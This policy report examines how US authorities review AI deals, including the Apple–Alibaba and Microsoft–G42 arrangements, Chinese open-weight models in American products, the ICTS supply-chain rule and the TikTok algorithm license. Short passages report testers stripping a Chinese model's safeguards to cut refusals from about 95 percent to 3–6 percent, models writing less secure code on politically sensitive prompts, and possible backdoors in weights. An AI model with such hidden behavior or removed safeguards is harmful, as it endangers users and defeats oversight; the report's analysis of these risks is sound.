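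The President could probably have banned the deal outright under his emergency economic powers, but those powers do not provide for a review with a standard, a deadline and a decision that the companies could rely on. Officials did have influence over Apple through other matters. For instance, the administration had exempted smartphones from its steepest new tariffs on Chinese goods in April 2025 and could have ended the exemption.

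### What happened to the deal

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, held up the deal in 2025, when the applications from Apple and Alibaba stalled there amid tension between the US and Chinese governments, according to OODA Loop. In March 2026 the features briefly went live by mistake. The regulator registered Apple's service that July, along with six other smartphone services, including Samsung's and Huawei's. Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK'd to Launch in China* (2026) notes that Baidu confirmed it was working with Apple too.

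By then Apple's plans had changed. Gulf Times' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support* (2026), a Reuters story, cites three people who said Apple had trained a language model specifically for China, in partnership with Alibaba. Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own model there. Their account weakens the claim that Apple had to use a Chinese model, although Apple still needed a Chinese company's support and more than a year of regulatory work.

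Apple announced the result on October 31, 2026. According to *Apple confirms its AI features reach China in December, with Qwen* (Constantin, 2026), the basic features, such as translation and email summaries, run on Apple's own models, and Qwen is an option inside Siri, the writing tools and the camera feature. Developers began testing the features on November 4, and Apple planned to release them to everyone in December. The newest version of Siri is not included.

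The announced terms partly resolve the questions that Apple's executives could not answer in 2025. Users choose whether to turn Qwen on, and the phone asks permission before it sends Alibaba a question, document or image. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Alibaba said it would not train its models on the requests or responses. If Alibaba keeps that promise, the deal will help Qwen much less than Krishnamoorthi feared. But no American agency has a role in checking whether it does, and Alibaba would still have to obey a Chinese government demand for the data.

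It is unclear whether pressure from Washington influenced these terms. Apple asks iPhone users elsewhere for similar permission before it sends requests to ChatGPT, so it may have planned to do the same in China all along. Reuters explained the separate model as a way to give Apple more control over AI on its own devices. Critics of the original plan might not welcome the change, because engineers who train a model together can learn a good deal from each other, while connecting a phone to a finished model requires little exchange of know-how. If Apple taught Alibaba anything valuable, the arrangement would resemble the transfers of intellectual property and support that Senator Cornyn wanted CFIUS to review in 2017.

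### Microsoft's terms with G42

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. The UAE's national security adviser oversees the company, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined its board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies planned to sell AI together in other countries.

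Because of G42's history with China, American officials feared that Chinese companies could gain access to American technology through it. Under pressure from Washington, G42 said in late 2023 that it would cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and sell its investments in China, as Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* recounts. G42 made this pledge before Microsoft invested, so the deal was partly a reward for it.

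CFIUS had no authority over Microsoft's deal either, because Microsoft was buying part of a foreign company. The outbound rule did not yet exist, and it does not cover the UAE now. But G42 needed advanced American chips, and since late 2023 American companies had needed a license to ship them to the UAE. If the Commerce Department did not like the terms, it could therefore make it very hard for the partnership to grow.

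Microsoft (2024) called those terms a "binding agreement" on the secure and responsible development of AI, and said the companies had written it in close consultation with both governments. It did not publish the text. Much of what is known comes from reporting by The New York Times and from Smith's May 2024 interview with Reuters.

G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations. It would have to identify its customers and prevent Chinese companies from using Microsoft's technology to train AI models. It also promised to follow American rules as they changed. At first Microsoft would supply services that ran on advanced chips, and in a later phase it might send model weights to the UAE. The protections for that later phase were unfinished. Smith said that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate, restricted area inside a data center for the chips and the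 weights, because nobody yet had a practical way to keep weights encrypted while a model was running.

These promises went further than the law required. In 2024 no American rule specifically restricted the export of model weights, and a proposed rule requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers had not taken effect. If G42 had been buying an American AI company, CFIUS might have asked for many of the same conditions in a mitigation agreement.

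### Who could enforce the assurances

Microsoft called the document an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", but its parties were Microsoft and G42. Smith told Reuters that if G42 broke the terms, Microsoft could take it to arbitration in London and seek financial penalties. Arbitration there avoided the Emirati courts, but it left enforcement to Microsoft, which had invested in G42 and whose president sat on G42's board. Microsoft would have had to accuse its partner of a breach in a region where it wanted to grow.

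Microsoft had a reason to be strict, since American officials could have refused its future chip licenses over a leak to China or a suspected breach of the agreement. But no statute gave the government a right to inspect G42 under the agreement or to penalize a breach. Smith described Commerce's process for approving later steps as informal.

Members of Congress objected to both the risk and the process. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House China committee, asked Commerce to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its Chinese ties. After the Microsoft deal, Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not been fully briefed and doubted that the protections against Chinese espionage were adequate. In July he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before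 the partnership went further. They were in much the same position as the officials who questioned Apple a year later, because the contract was private and the executive branch did not need their consent.

The government gained more control over the arrangement when it came to involve chip exports. In December 2024, Axios reported that Commerce had approved the export of advanced chips to a data center that Microsoft operated in the UAE, on condition that Microsoft keep out people working for Chinese organizations or for companies on the Entity List. This made part of what G42 had promised Microsoft a legal obligation of Microsoft to the government. Breaching a license condition violates export control law, and Commerce can respond with fines or by refusing later licenses.

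### From one company's assurances to a government program

The Trump administration dealt with the UAE more directly. When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership and a plan for G42 to build a very large data center campus. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to America's and to guard against the diversion of American technology. It also promised to pay for data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, a commitment unrelated to keeping chips away from China. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said there was no clarity about how the Emiratis would prevent China from getting the chips.

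In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to G42 itself, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 no longer had to rely on Microsoft for access to American chips. Microsoft kept its partnership and its own licenses, and announced that month that its total investment in the UAE would be $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029. The new approvals supplemented the 2024 assurances without formally replacing them, but the main conditions now came from Commerce's licenses rather than Microsoft's contract.

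The administration has also tried to make such deals routine. An executive order in July 2025 created the American AI exports program, which promotes packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications to foreign buyers. A group of companies proposes a package, names the countries it hopes to sell to, and explains who would build and run the data centers. If Commerce chooses the package, the companies get faster decisions on export licenses, priority for federal loans and guarantees, and diplomatic help abroad, according to iFeng's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. The packages must still comply with export controls and the outbound rule.

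A Commerce Department official told IANS that the department had received 78 applications to its AI export program by July 2026, three times as many as it expected (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In November the department selected the first 33 packages and said that companies could apply from November 30 for help with particular sales, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic might be among the companies involved.

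The program involves officials in licensing and distribution deals before companies sign them, which CFIUS cannot do. If companies came to depend on its benefits, Commerce could insist on protections like those in the G42 agreement, and the program could become an indirect form of review. But participation is voluntary, and the purpose is to sell more American AI. A company with a risky deal and enough money of its own can stay out, as long as the deal needs no export license. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government risks giving its approval to deals that companies would have made anyway. The large number of applications does not show otherwise, since companies would apply for cheaper credit and faster licenses whether or not they needed them.

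Foreign buyers also have to trust that Washington will not cut them off later, and the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models damaged that trust. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts think sudden decisions about access to advanced models are undermining the government's sales effort. One advantage of a G42-style agreement was that the buyer knew most of the conditions when it signed.

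Commerce is making some protections mandatory. On November 15, 2026, it issued a rule meant to stop customers from avoiding export restrictions by remotely renting advanced American chips in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licenses for five more countries. The G42 agreement tried to solve the same problem by contract for one company. A rule can cover every data center with the listed chips, but it does not cover a model that someone copies and runs on other hardware.

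### Pressure and negotiated conditions

The main difference between the two cases is that G42 needed chips that Commerce could refuse to license, so Commerce could attach conditions, while Apple needed nothing from the American government for its deal with Alibaba. Officials who disliked that deal could only ask questions and publicize their concerns, and Apple could wait. An administration can therefore negotiate the terms of an AI contract only if the contract includes a controlled item. Fewer deals will include one as more capable models run on less powerful chips or on chips from other countries.

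Neither method gives the companies a final decision. Apple has no equivalent of the safe harbor that comes with CFIUS clearance, and the next Congress could raise the same questions. G42 has licenses for specific quantities of chips and may have to negotiate again for more. The public also learns little from either method. The text of the G42 assurances is still private, and the U.S. government never announced a conclusion about Alibaba, whereas Britain's order against the University of Manchester named the technology and the risk.

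Informal pressure can work when the company has an alternative. In 2022 Apple considered buying memory chips for iPhones from YMTC, a Chinese manufacturer, and dropped the plan after scrutiny from Congress. It could buy similar chips from South Korean, Japanese and American suppliers. Apple had no American supplier for AI in China, so giving up Alibaba would have meant finding another Chinese partner or selling phones there without the AI features.

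In 2026, senators cited the YMTC case as a precedent when they asked Apple not to buy memory from CXMT, another Chinese chip maker. In a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, they doubted that Apple would use the chips only in devices sold in China, because a single purchasing decision could extend their use worldwide. Extending Qwen would be even easier, since Apple could do it with a software update. Apple has announced no such plan, and its American customers already have ChatGPT. But if Apple did offer Qwen to Americans, the model would be part of a product in the United States, and officials would have more powers to use.

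## Chinese models inside American products

Apple plans to offer Qwen only in China, but other American companies already run Chinese models in products for Americans. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on the practice. CFIUS and the outbound investment rule do not cover this use of Chinese models, but the supply-chain rule probably does. That rule lets the Commerce Department ban or restrict information technology linked to foreign adversaries.

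### What the investigation found

The committees began their investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused both companies of making decisions that "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day". In July the committees extended the investigation to the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies handed over documents and briefed committee staff, who also received classified briefings and met privately with federal agencies, AI developers and academics. The resulting report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, is on the website of the House Committee on Homeland Security.

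IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes companies using Chinese models mostly for ordinary office work. It reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese "model families" that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low, so the count is a poor measure of how much DoorDash relies on any of them.

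Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its product Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which covers roughly the first 20 pages of the committees' report, found no accusation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken a law. The committees call the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". Three companies cannot show how common it is to use Chinese models, so the committees turned to download counts, which show that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on the leading website for open models. Downloads are a rough measure, because an automated system may fetch the same model many times, and one download can serve a million customers.

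### Why companies choose them

The committees and the companies agree that businesses use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough for the job. A company that holds the weights can train the model further on its own support records and pay only for the computing, while the strongest American models are mostly available only through hosted access. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

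AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models, were Chinese. Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told the news agency that it also uses Qwen, after substantially retraining it for accuracy and neutrality.

### Documented risks and inferred ones

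The committees have good evidence that buyers often can't tell which model is inside a product. Anysphere's customers were software developers, the people most likely to notice, and it still took an outsider to find the Moonshot model. If someone discovered a serious flaw in a Chinese base model, many companies that depended on it through a supplier would not know they were affected.

The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. This defect would matter most in a coding tool. But the researchers did not test these three companies' products, and further training can change how a model behaves.

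Some of the most alarming evidence concerns attackers using Chinese models. The US standards agency NIST called a new model from the Chinese developer Zhipu the most capable open-weight model released so far at cyber operations. For an estimated $4,400, testers cut the share of harmful requests it refused from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. The report also describes attacks on South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Banning these models from American products would not remove this danger, because criminals could still download them.

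The same is largely true of two further complaints. US security agencies concluded that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on a large scale. Chinese military tenders have called for DeepSeek and other models, some from the families American companies use. Both are reasons not to help these developers, but neither makes a copy of Qwen on an American server more dangerous to Airbnb's guests, since that copy has no connection to the one a Chinese military unit runs.

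The chairmen infer their main warning, about dependence, from history. In 2012 a House committee warned about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect dependence on Chinese AI models to follow the same course and be harder to undo, because companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products.

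DoorDash's evidence only partly supports this. The company said that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. No carrier could have replaced its cell towers that quickly. But tracing does look harder for models than for towers, and switching may take longer as companies build more around one model.

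The report has better evidence that the terms for using Chinese models are changing. Some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Either change could prevent a company that relies on an older model from getting the next version.

The risk of sabotage is also inferred so far. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to the Commerce Secretary that backdoors "may be embedded" in Chinese weights and that audits give only limited assurance, according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He is right that inspection can't rule out backdoors. But IANS's and Bot Mutiny's accounts of the House report mention no case in which a Chinese model leaked the three companies' data or sabotaged their work. The committees accept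 that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

### The replies

Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses only a few Chinese ones, through approved American providers that keep the data separate. This is compatible with the committees' figures, since a company can use many models and still use a Chinese one for a high-volume task. None of the three companies immediately responded to inquiries for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicizing technology would "only stifle global AI advances".

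Supporters of open models object more to the likely remedy, a ban, than to the facts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), pointed out that many of the best open models are Chinese. A ban would therefore remove much of the competition that keeps prices down. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) warned that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. This argument is strong but would weaken if American open models caught up. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* accepts that Chinese developers are now the default choice and proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights as the American response.

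The chairmen agree with part of this. Their report says the United States lacks an open-weight competitor at the price and performance buyers want.

### What the chairmen recommend

The report makes 12 recommendations, under headings that run from building an American alternative to setting lasting rules with allies. Those that IANS, Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe are:

- an American open-weight AI initiative;
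- a standard for recording where a model came from;
- an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- systematic government evaluation of Chinese models;
- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process;
- a ban on them in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure;
- closer scrutiny of American firms that sell labeled training data to Chinese developers.

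None of these would create a review of individual deals. The waiver process comes closest, because an official would presumably decide case by case whether an agency or contractor could use a Chinese model. But the official would be judging the agency's or contractor's use of the model, so Airbnb would not need a waiver to answer its guests with Qwen.

### Why a download escapes review

Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had never paid one. A review like the ones CFIUS runs depends on a transaction, which is missing when there is no agreement or payment.

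Officials could delay a negotiated contract for a Chinese model before it is signed. When a company adopts a model without such a contract, officials may not learn of it until the company has been using the model for months.

American companies can also use Chinese models without paying the developers, so spending on Chinese suppliers reveals almost nothing about that use. Airbnb pays American companies for its servers, so its bank records would show purchases of computing in the United States whichever model it ran there.

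The government would also have no Chinese party to bind. Alibaba has no role in Airbnb's assistant, so it has nothing to promise in a mitigation agreement. It couldn't withdraw the weights either, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Officials could set conditions for Airbnb, but that would be regulating an American company's software, and the same conditions would make sense for thousands of other companies.

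A review of foreign deals would also exclude Anysphere's sales of Cursor to American customers, because Anysphere is itself an American company.

Chinese developers may make some of these deals reviewable again by requiring their largest users to negotiate a license. Such an agreement would have a named seller, terms and probably a fee. A review limited to these agreements could take place before the American company commits itself. Companies could avoid it by staying with an older model under the older license, and smaller companies would not have to negotiate.

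### How the supply-chain rule works

The supply-chain rule for information and communications technology and services (ICTS) avoids most of these problems because it does not depend on a deal in the ordinary sense. The rule is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. President Trump declared such an emergency over foreign technology in Executive Order 13873 in 2019 and gave the Commerce Secretary the power to act on it. The emergency lapses unless the president extends it each year.

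Commerce published interim rules in January 2021 and a final version in December 2024. *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (Federal Register, 2024) explains the final version. The rules define a transaction as any "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of the technology, including continuing activity such as software updates. Importation includes bringing technology into the country electronically, but the rules don't cover exports.

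Some commenters asked Commerce to limit "dealing in" to financial transactions. Commerce refused because companies sometimes provide technology free, and its definition includes receiving and licensing. It also rejected requests to exclude research and information in the public domain. It dropped thresholds that had limited some reviews to products with more than a million users or units sold, reasoning that a few sensitive users could create a serious risk.

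Nobody has to notify Commerce of a transaction. The department decides in these steps:

1. It opens a review after another agency refers a case, or on its own initiative.
2. It checks that the transaction is within the rule. The transaction must involve a person or property under American jurisdiction and some foreign interest, must have been under way or completed on or after January 19, 2021, and must concern a listed type of technology. The list includes artificial intelligence.
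3. It asks whether a company that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over designed, developed, made or supplied the technology. A headquarters in China is enough.
4. It judges the risk. The transaction must pose an undue risk of sabotage to information technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.
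5. After consulting other agencies, it issues an initial determination. The parties it notifies can dispute the findings or offer safeguards.
6. After consulting the agencies again, it makes a final determination to ban the transaction, allow it with conditions, or allow it. It publishes any ban.

Commerce does not review any transaction that CFIUS is reviewing or has finished reviewing, but it can review a separate contract between the same parties. If CFIUS cleared a Chinese developer's purchase of a small stake in an American app company, Commerce could still examine the app's use of that developer's model.

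The government has formally had the power to review a licensing deal for foreign technology since 2021, but the Commerce Department has not used it that way. The department said in 2024 that every review so far had covered everything one supplier provided, because the risk came from the supplier rather than any particular customer's contract.

### Kaspersky and connected cars

Commerce issued its first ban under the rule in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Kaspersky could not sign new American customers after July 20 or send updates after September 29. Commerce argued that Moscow could compel the company to cooperate. It also argued that antivirus software has deep access to a computer and takes constant updates from its maker, who could insert malicious code or withhold protection.

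The order also barred American firms from reselling Kaspersky's software, licensing it for resale or building it into their own products, where a buyer might not know it was present. Commerce made Kaspersky and the businesses that distributed its software responsible for complying, and individuals who kept using their copies faced no penalty.

Commerce wrote a general rule for cars in January 2025. It bans the sale of passenger vehicles that contain certain connectivity hardware, connectivity software or automated driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027 and most of the hardware ban with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare each year that they comply, and they can apply for authorization to do something the rule forbids.

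That rule has an exception for open-source software, which Commerce defined as software whose full human-readable source code is available for anyone to use, change and share. The exception no longer applies if a company modifies the code for its own product and keeps the changes private. If Commerce used the same wording for AI, most open-weight models would probably not qualify, because weights are not readable source code. A version that Airbnb had customized would also not qualify if the company kept its changes private.

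### What the rule could do about an AI model

A downloaded Chinese model fits Commerce's definitions well. The download is an import by electronic means, running the model is a use, and it doesn't matter that no money changes hands. Commerce could follow the Kaspersky case and bar American companies from hosting or reselling one developer's models or building them into products. It could instead follow the car rule and ban Chinese models from a class of products, such as control systems for power grids. Or it could allow them with conditions, such as requiring companies to run them on American servers and test them before use.

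The Kaspersky reasoning would apply only partly, because a downloaded model does not need to contact its developer or accept updates from it. Commerce would have to rely on hidden behavior that may have been present in the model from the start, on unsafe code, or on the economic danger of dependence. It would have less evidence for these than for the access that an antivirus program has by design. Commerce would have a stronger case against models hosted on a Chinese developer's own servers, because users' data go to the developer.

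A company could also challenge an order in court. The emergency powers law does not let a president regulate the import of "information or informational materials", and courts relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok in 2020. A file of weights is literally information but works as software, so the result of a challenge is hard to predict.

A ban on Chinese models would be much easier to enforce against Airbnb, which runs its models through American service providers that Commerce could easily identify, than against individuals and small firms. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce, which is true for those smaller users. A ban on hosting and resale would remove most of the large commercial uses, but copies of the models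 would keep circulating.

Commerce had not used the rule on an AI model by late November 2026. In 2025 it considered supply-chain restrictions on Chinese models and adding several developers to the Entity List, according to Axios. The Entity List would have been a poor substitute because it restricts what Americans may send to a company. Zhipu is already on the list, and Americans can still download its weights. The administration also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

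The milder idea under discussion in November was disclosure. Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim was to discourage the practice without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea. Such a rule would have exposed the origin of Composer 2 sooner, but it would not have shown whether the model was safe.

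### Bans on government purchases

Washington has gone further in restricting what the government itself buys. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that some federal agencies and several states had banned DeepSeek from government devices. That year, members of Congress introduced a bill to keep AI from foreign adversaries out of all federal agencies, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, or with companies they control, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

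These bans need much less legal justification than the supply-chain rule, because a government can decide what to buy without proving that a product threatens the country. They are also easier to enforce, since a contractor that lies about its software risks losing its contracts and paying penalties. But they apply only to agencies and the companies that sell to them. The government can use such a ban first and the supply-chain rule later, as it did with Kaspersky. It ordered agencies to remove the company's software in 2017, seven years before Commerce stopped sales to everyone else.

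A ban aimed at Chinese suppliers can also miss Chinese models. The Pentagon's contracting rule applies when the department does business with a listed company, but an American contractor that downloads a Chinese model for free has no Chinese supplier. The House chairmen's proposal would apply to the model itself, so it would need the bill of materials to work. Agencies also have trouble identifying Chinese models in their own systems. Reuters found in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help the public search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology.

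## TikTok's algorithm license and the rules on sharing data

The national security review of the short-video app TikTok began with the purchase of a company and ended with an American joint venture licensing a Chinese algorithm. During that review, Congress passed a law forbidding certain contracts between the app's American operation and its former owner, ByteDance of Beijing. A separate Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, bans or restricts contracts that would give Chinese companies large amounts of Americans' personal data.

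### The Musical.ly purchase

ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a lip-syncing app, in 2017 and merged it with TikTok the next year. CFIUS apparently did not review the purchase before it closed, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Orders Chinese Company ByteDance to Divest Its Holdings in TikTok* (2020), so the deal had no safe harbor from later review. CFIUS began a review in 2019 over concerns about China's access to users' personal data (Winston & Strawn, *President Trump Accepts CFIUS's Recommendation, Orders TikTok's Chinese Owner to Divest*). The committee unanimously recommended action, and on August 14, 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to undo the purchase.

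CFIUS had jurisdiction only because ByteDance had bought an existing business. If ByteDance had built its American audience from nothing, TikTok's American operation would have been a greenfield investment outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, even with the same data and the same algorithm.

Once the government had jurisdiction, it could make broad demands. The White House's 2020 order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Musical.ly by ByteDance Ltd*, gave ByteDance 90 days to divest every asset, "wherever located", that it used to enable or support TikTok in the United States. That description fits the recommendation algorithm, even though ByteDance develops and maintains it in China. ByteDance also had to give up its American users' data and destroy its copies. When CFIUS assessed a buyer, it could consider any contractual relationship between the buyer and ByteDance, so a plan to license the algorithm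 from ByteDance would have counted against a sale.

ByteDance challenged the order in court. In February 2021 the court paused the case so that the Biden administration could look for a solution short of a sale, and the two sides negotiated a security agreement through 2021 and 2022. Officials decided that ByteDance's proposal did not reduce the risk enough, and nobody signed it.

### A law about contracts after a sale

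In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which makes it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, maintain or update certain foreign-controlled apps in the United States. It covers every app that ByteDance operates, so it would apply to a ByteDance chatbot as well as to TikTok. The president can add other companies' apps if a foreign adversary controls the company, the app lets people generate, share and view content, and it has more than a million monthly users. Another Chinese company's chatbot might not qualify if its users cannot see one another's conversations.

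An app can escape the ban through a "qualified divestiture", which requires the president to make two findings. One is that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app. The Act treats a company as controlled if people from an adversary country own 20 percent or more of it. The other finding is that the sale rules out any "operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm" and any "agreement with respect to data sharing". CFIUS law generally does not cover standalone contracts, but here Congress treated two kinds of contract as a danger even after a sale.

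TikTok argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. On January 17, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it as applied to TikTok in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The vote was 9-0, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*. The Court assumed that free-speech protections applied, but it found that the government wanted to stop China from collecting sensitive data on 170 million Americans, a reason unrelated to what anyone said on the app.

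The government had also argued that China could covertly manipulate what users see. The appeals court accepted that argument, but the Supreme Court did not rely on it and stressed that its holding was narrow. This decision would therefore provide less support for banning a Chinese chatbot because of its slanted answers than for banning it because of the data it sends to China.

The Act took effect two days later, and President Trump postponed enforcement five times in 2025. The Act allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, if the president certified progress toward a sale.

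### Who owns and runs the American TikTok

On September 25, 2025, the president found that a proposed joint venture would be a qualified divestiture, and the deal closed in January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture's press release, lists three managing investors that each own 15 percent: the private equity firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42 helped to found. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the statutory limit.

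Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own nearly a third of the venture, and DW puts the figure at 30.1 percent. Together with ByteDance, they thus hold half of it. Many of those investors are American, so the venture can still be majority American-owned, but some of its owners also profit when ByteDance does. The White House's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) addresses this by having CFIUS sign an agreement with certain investors that aligns their financial incentives with the security terms. The 2020 ban on ByteDance's ownership ends once CFIUS has signed.

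ByteDance chooses one of the venture's seven directors and has no place on the security committee, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). The venture decides how to moderate content. It stores American users' data in Oracle's cloud in the United States and uses the data to retrain, test and update the recommendation algorithm. Oracle helps it review the source code. The venture's general counsel told the government that ByteDance's outside systems and staff may not directly access the data.

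The press release does not mention a license. In *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations*, Keller, Chuck and Cummings (2025) wrote in November that it was still unclear whether the American company would own the algorithm or license it long term. A December memo from TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, answered much of that question. According to Trivium China (2026), Chew said ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, cites a Congressional Research Service analysis that also describes the venture as licensing a copy of the algorithm.

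ByteDance also kept the businesses that earn much of the money. Its American companies still run advertising, marketing and online shopping, and make the American app work with TikTok in other countries. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok splits US workforce as ByteDance retains control of key operations (report)* describes notices telling some American employees that they would work for a ByteDance-owned company instead of the venture.

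The result looks a lot like a plan that ByteDance proposed years earlier (Fortune, 2026). The main difference is who owns the American operation. The government rejected ByteDance's plan in 2022 partly because it doubted that anyone could check the code, and the new owners now have to check it.

### Whether a license is cooperation

The president's argument that the deal is lawful depends on who operates the software. His order states that the venture controls the algorithm, the code and content moderation, leaving no operational relationship with ByteDance. If ByteDance delivered one copy and the venture now runs and retrains it alone, the argument is reasonable. The Act bans cooperation on the algorithm's "operation", but a company can pay for software for years without its maker helping to run it.

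Senator Edward Markey, who had opposed the Act, thinks the deal violates its spirit, if not its letter. His office's *Letter to TikTok USDS* (2026) called the license "the exact type of ongoing relationship" that Congress wanted to end. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which takes a harder line on China, also saw a legal problem, arguing that ByteDance's continuing control of the source code might let it manipulate what users see (FDD 2026). The Center for American Progress' *Congress Must Demand the Full Details of the TikTok Deal* asked why the algorithm would need monitoring if there were no cooperation on it.

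The dispute depends mostly on whether ByteDance keeps updating the algorithm. Markey asked whether ByteDance had made a single transfer or would keep supervising the code, and he requested a copy of the license. A single transfer would leave the venture with an aging copy of a system that ByteDance keeps improving. The venture also promises Americans a "global TikTok experience", which means exchanging videos with the worldwide app, and that is hard to sustain without technical coordination. If ByteDance supplies regular updates, the arrangement is much easier to describe as "cooperation".

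Updates also make the security checks harder. Markey cited a court declaration in which a Justice Department official said that TikTok's algorithms contained about two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. The official also said reviewers could not be sure whether a feature's purpose was commercial or malicious. Markey then described a hypothetical in which ByteDance presents a harmful change as an urgent security patch. The venture could install it without a full review or leave users exposed while it checked.

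Retraining might remove some of the risk, since it changes how the algorithm ranks videos. How much it removes depends on whether the venture retrains the whole system or only parts of it. Markey also asked about this, and he wanted answers by June 18, 2026. As with a downloaded Chinese language model, further training does not prove that all hidden behavior is gone.

The ban on data-sharing agreements raises similar questions, because a ByteDance company that sells advertising on the app would seem to need some information about the people who see the ads. Markey asked what user or technical data would go back to ByteDance, and how often.

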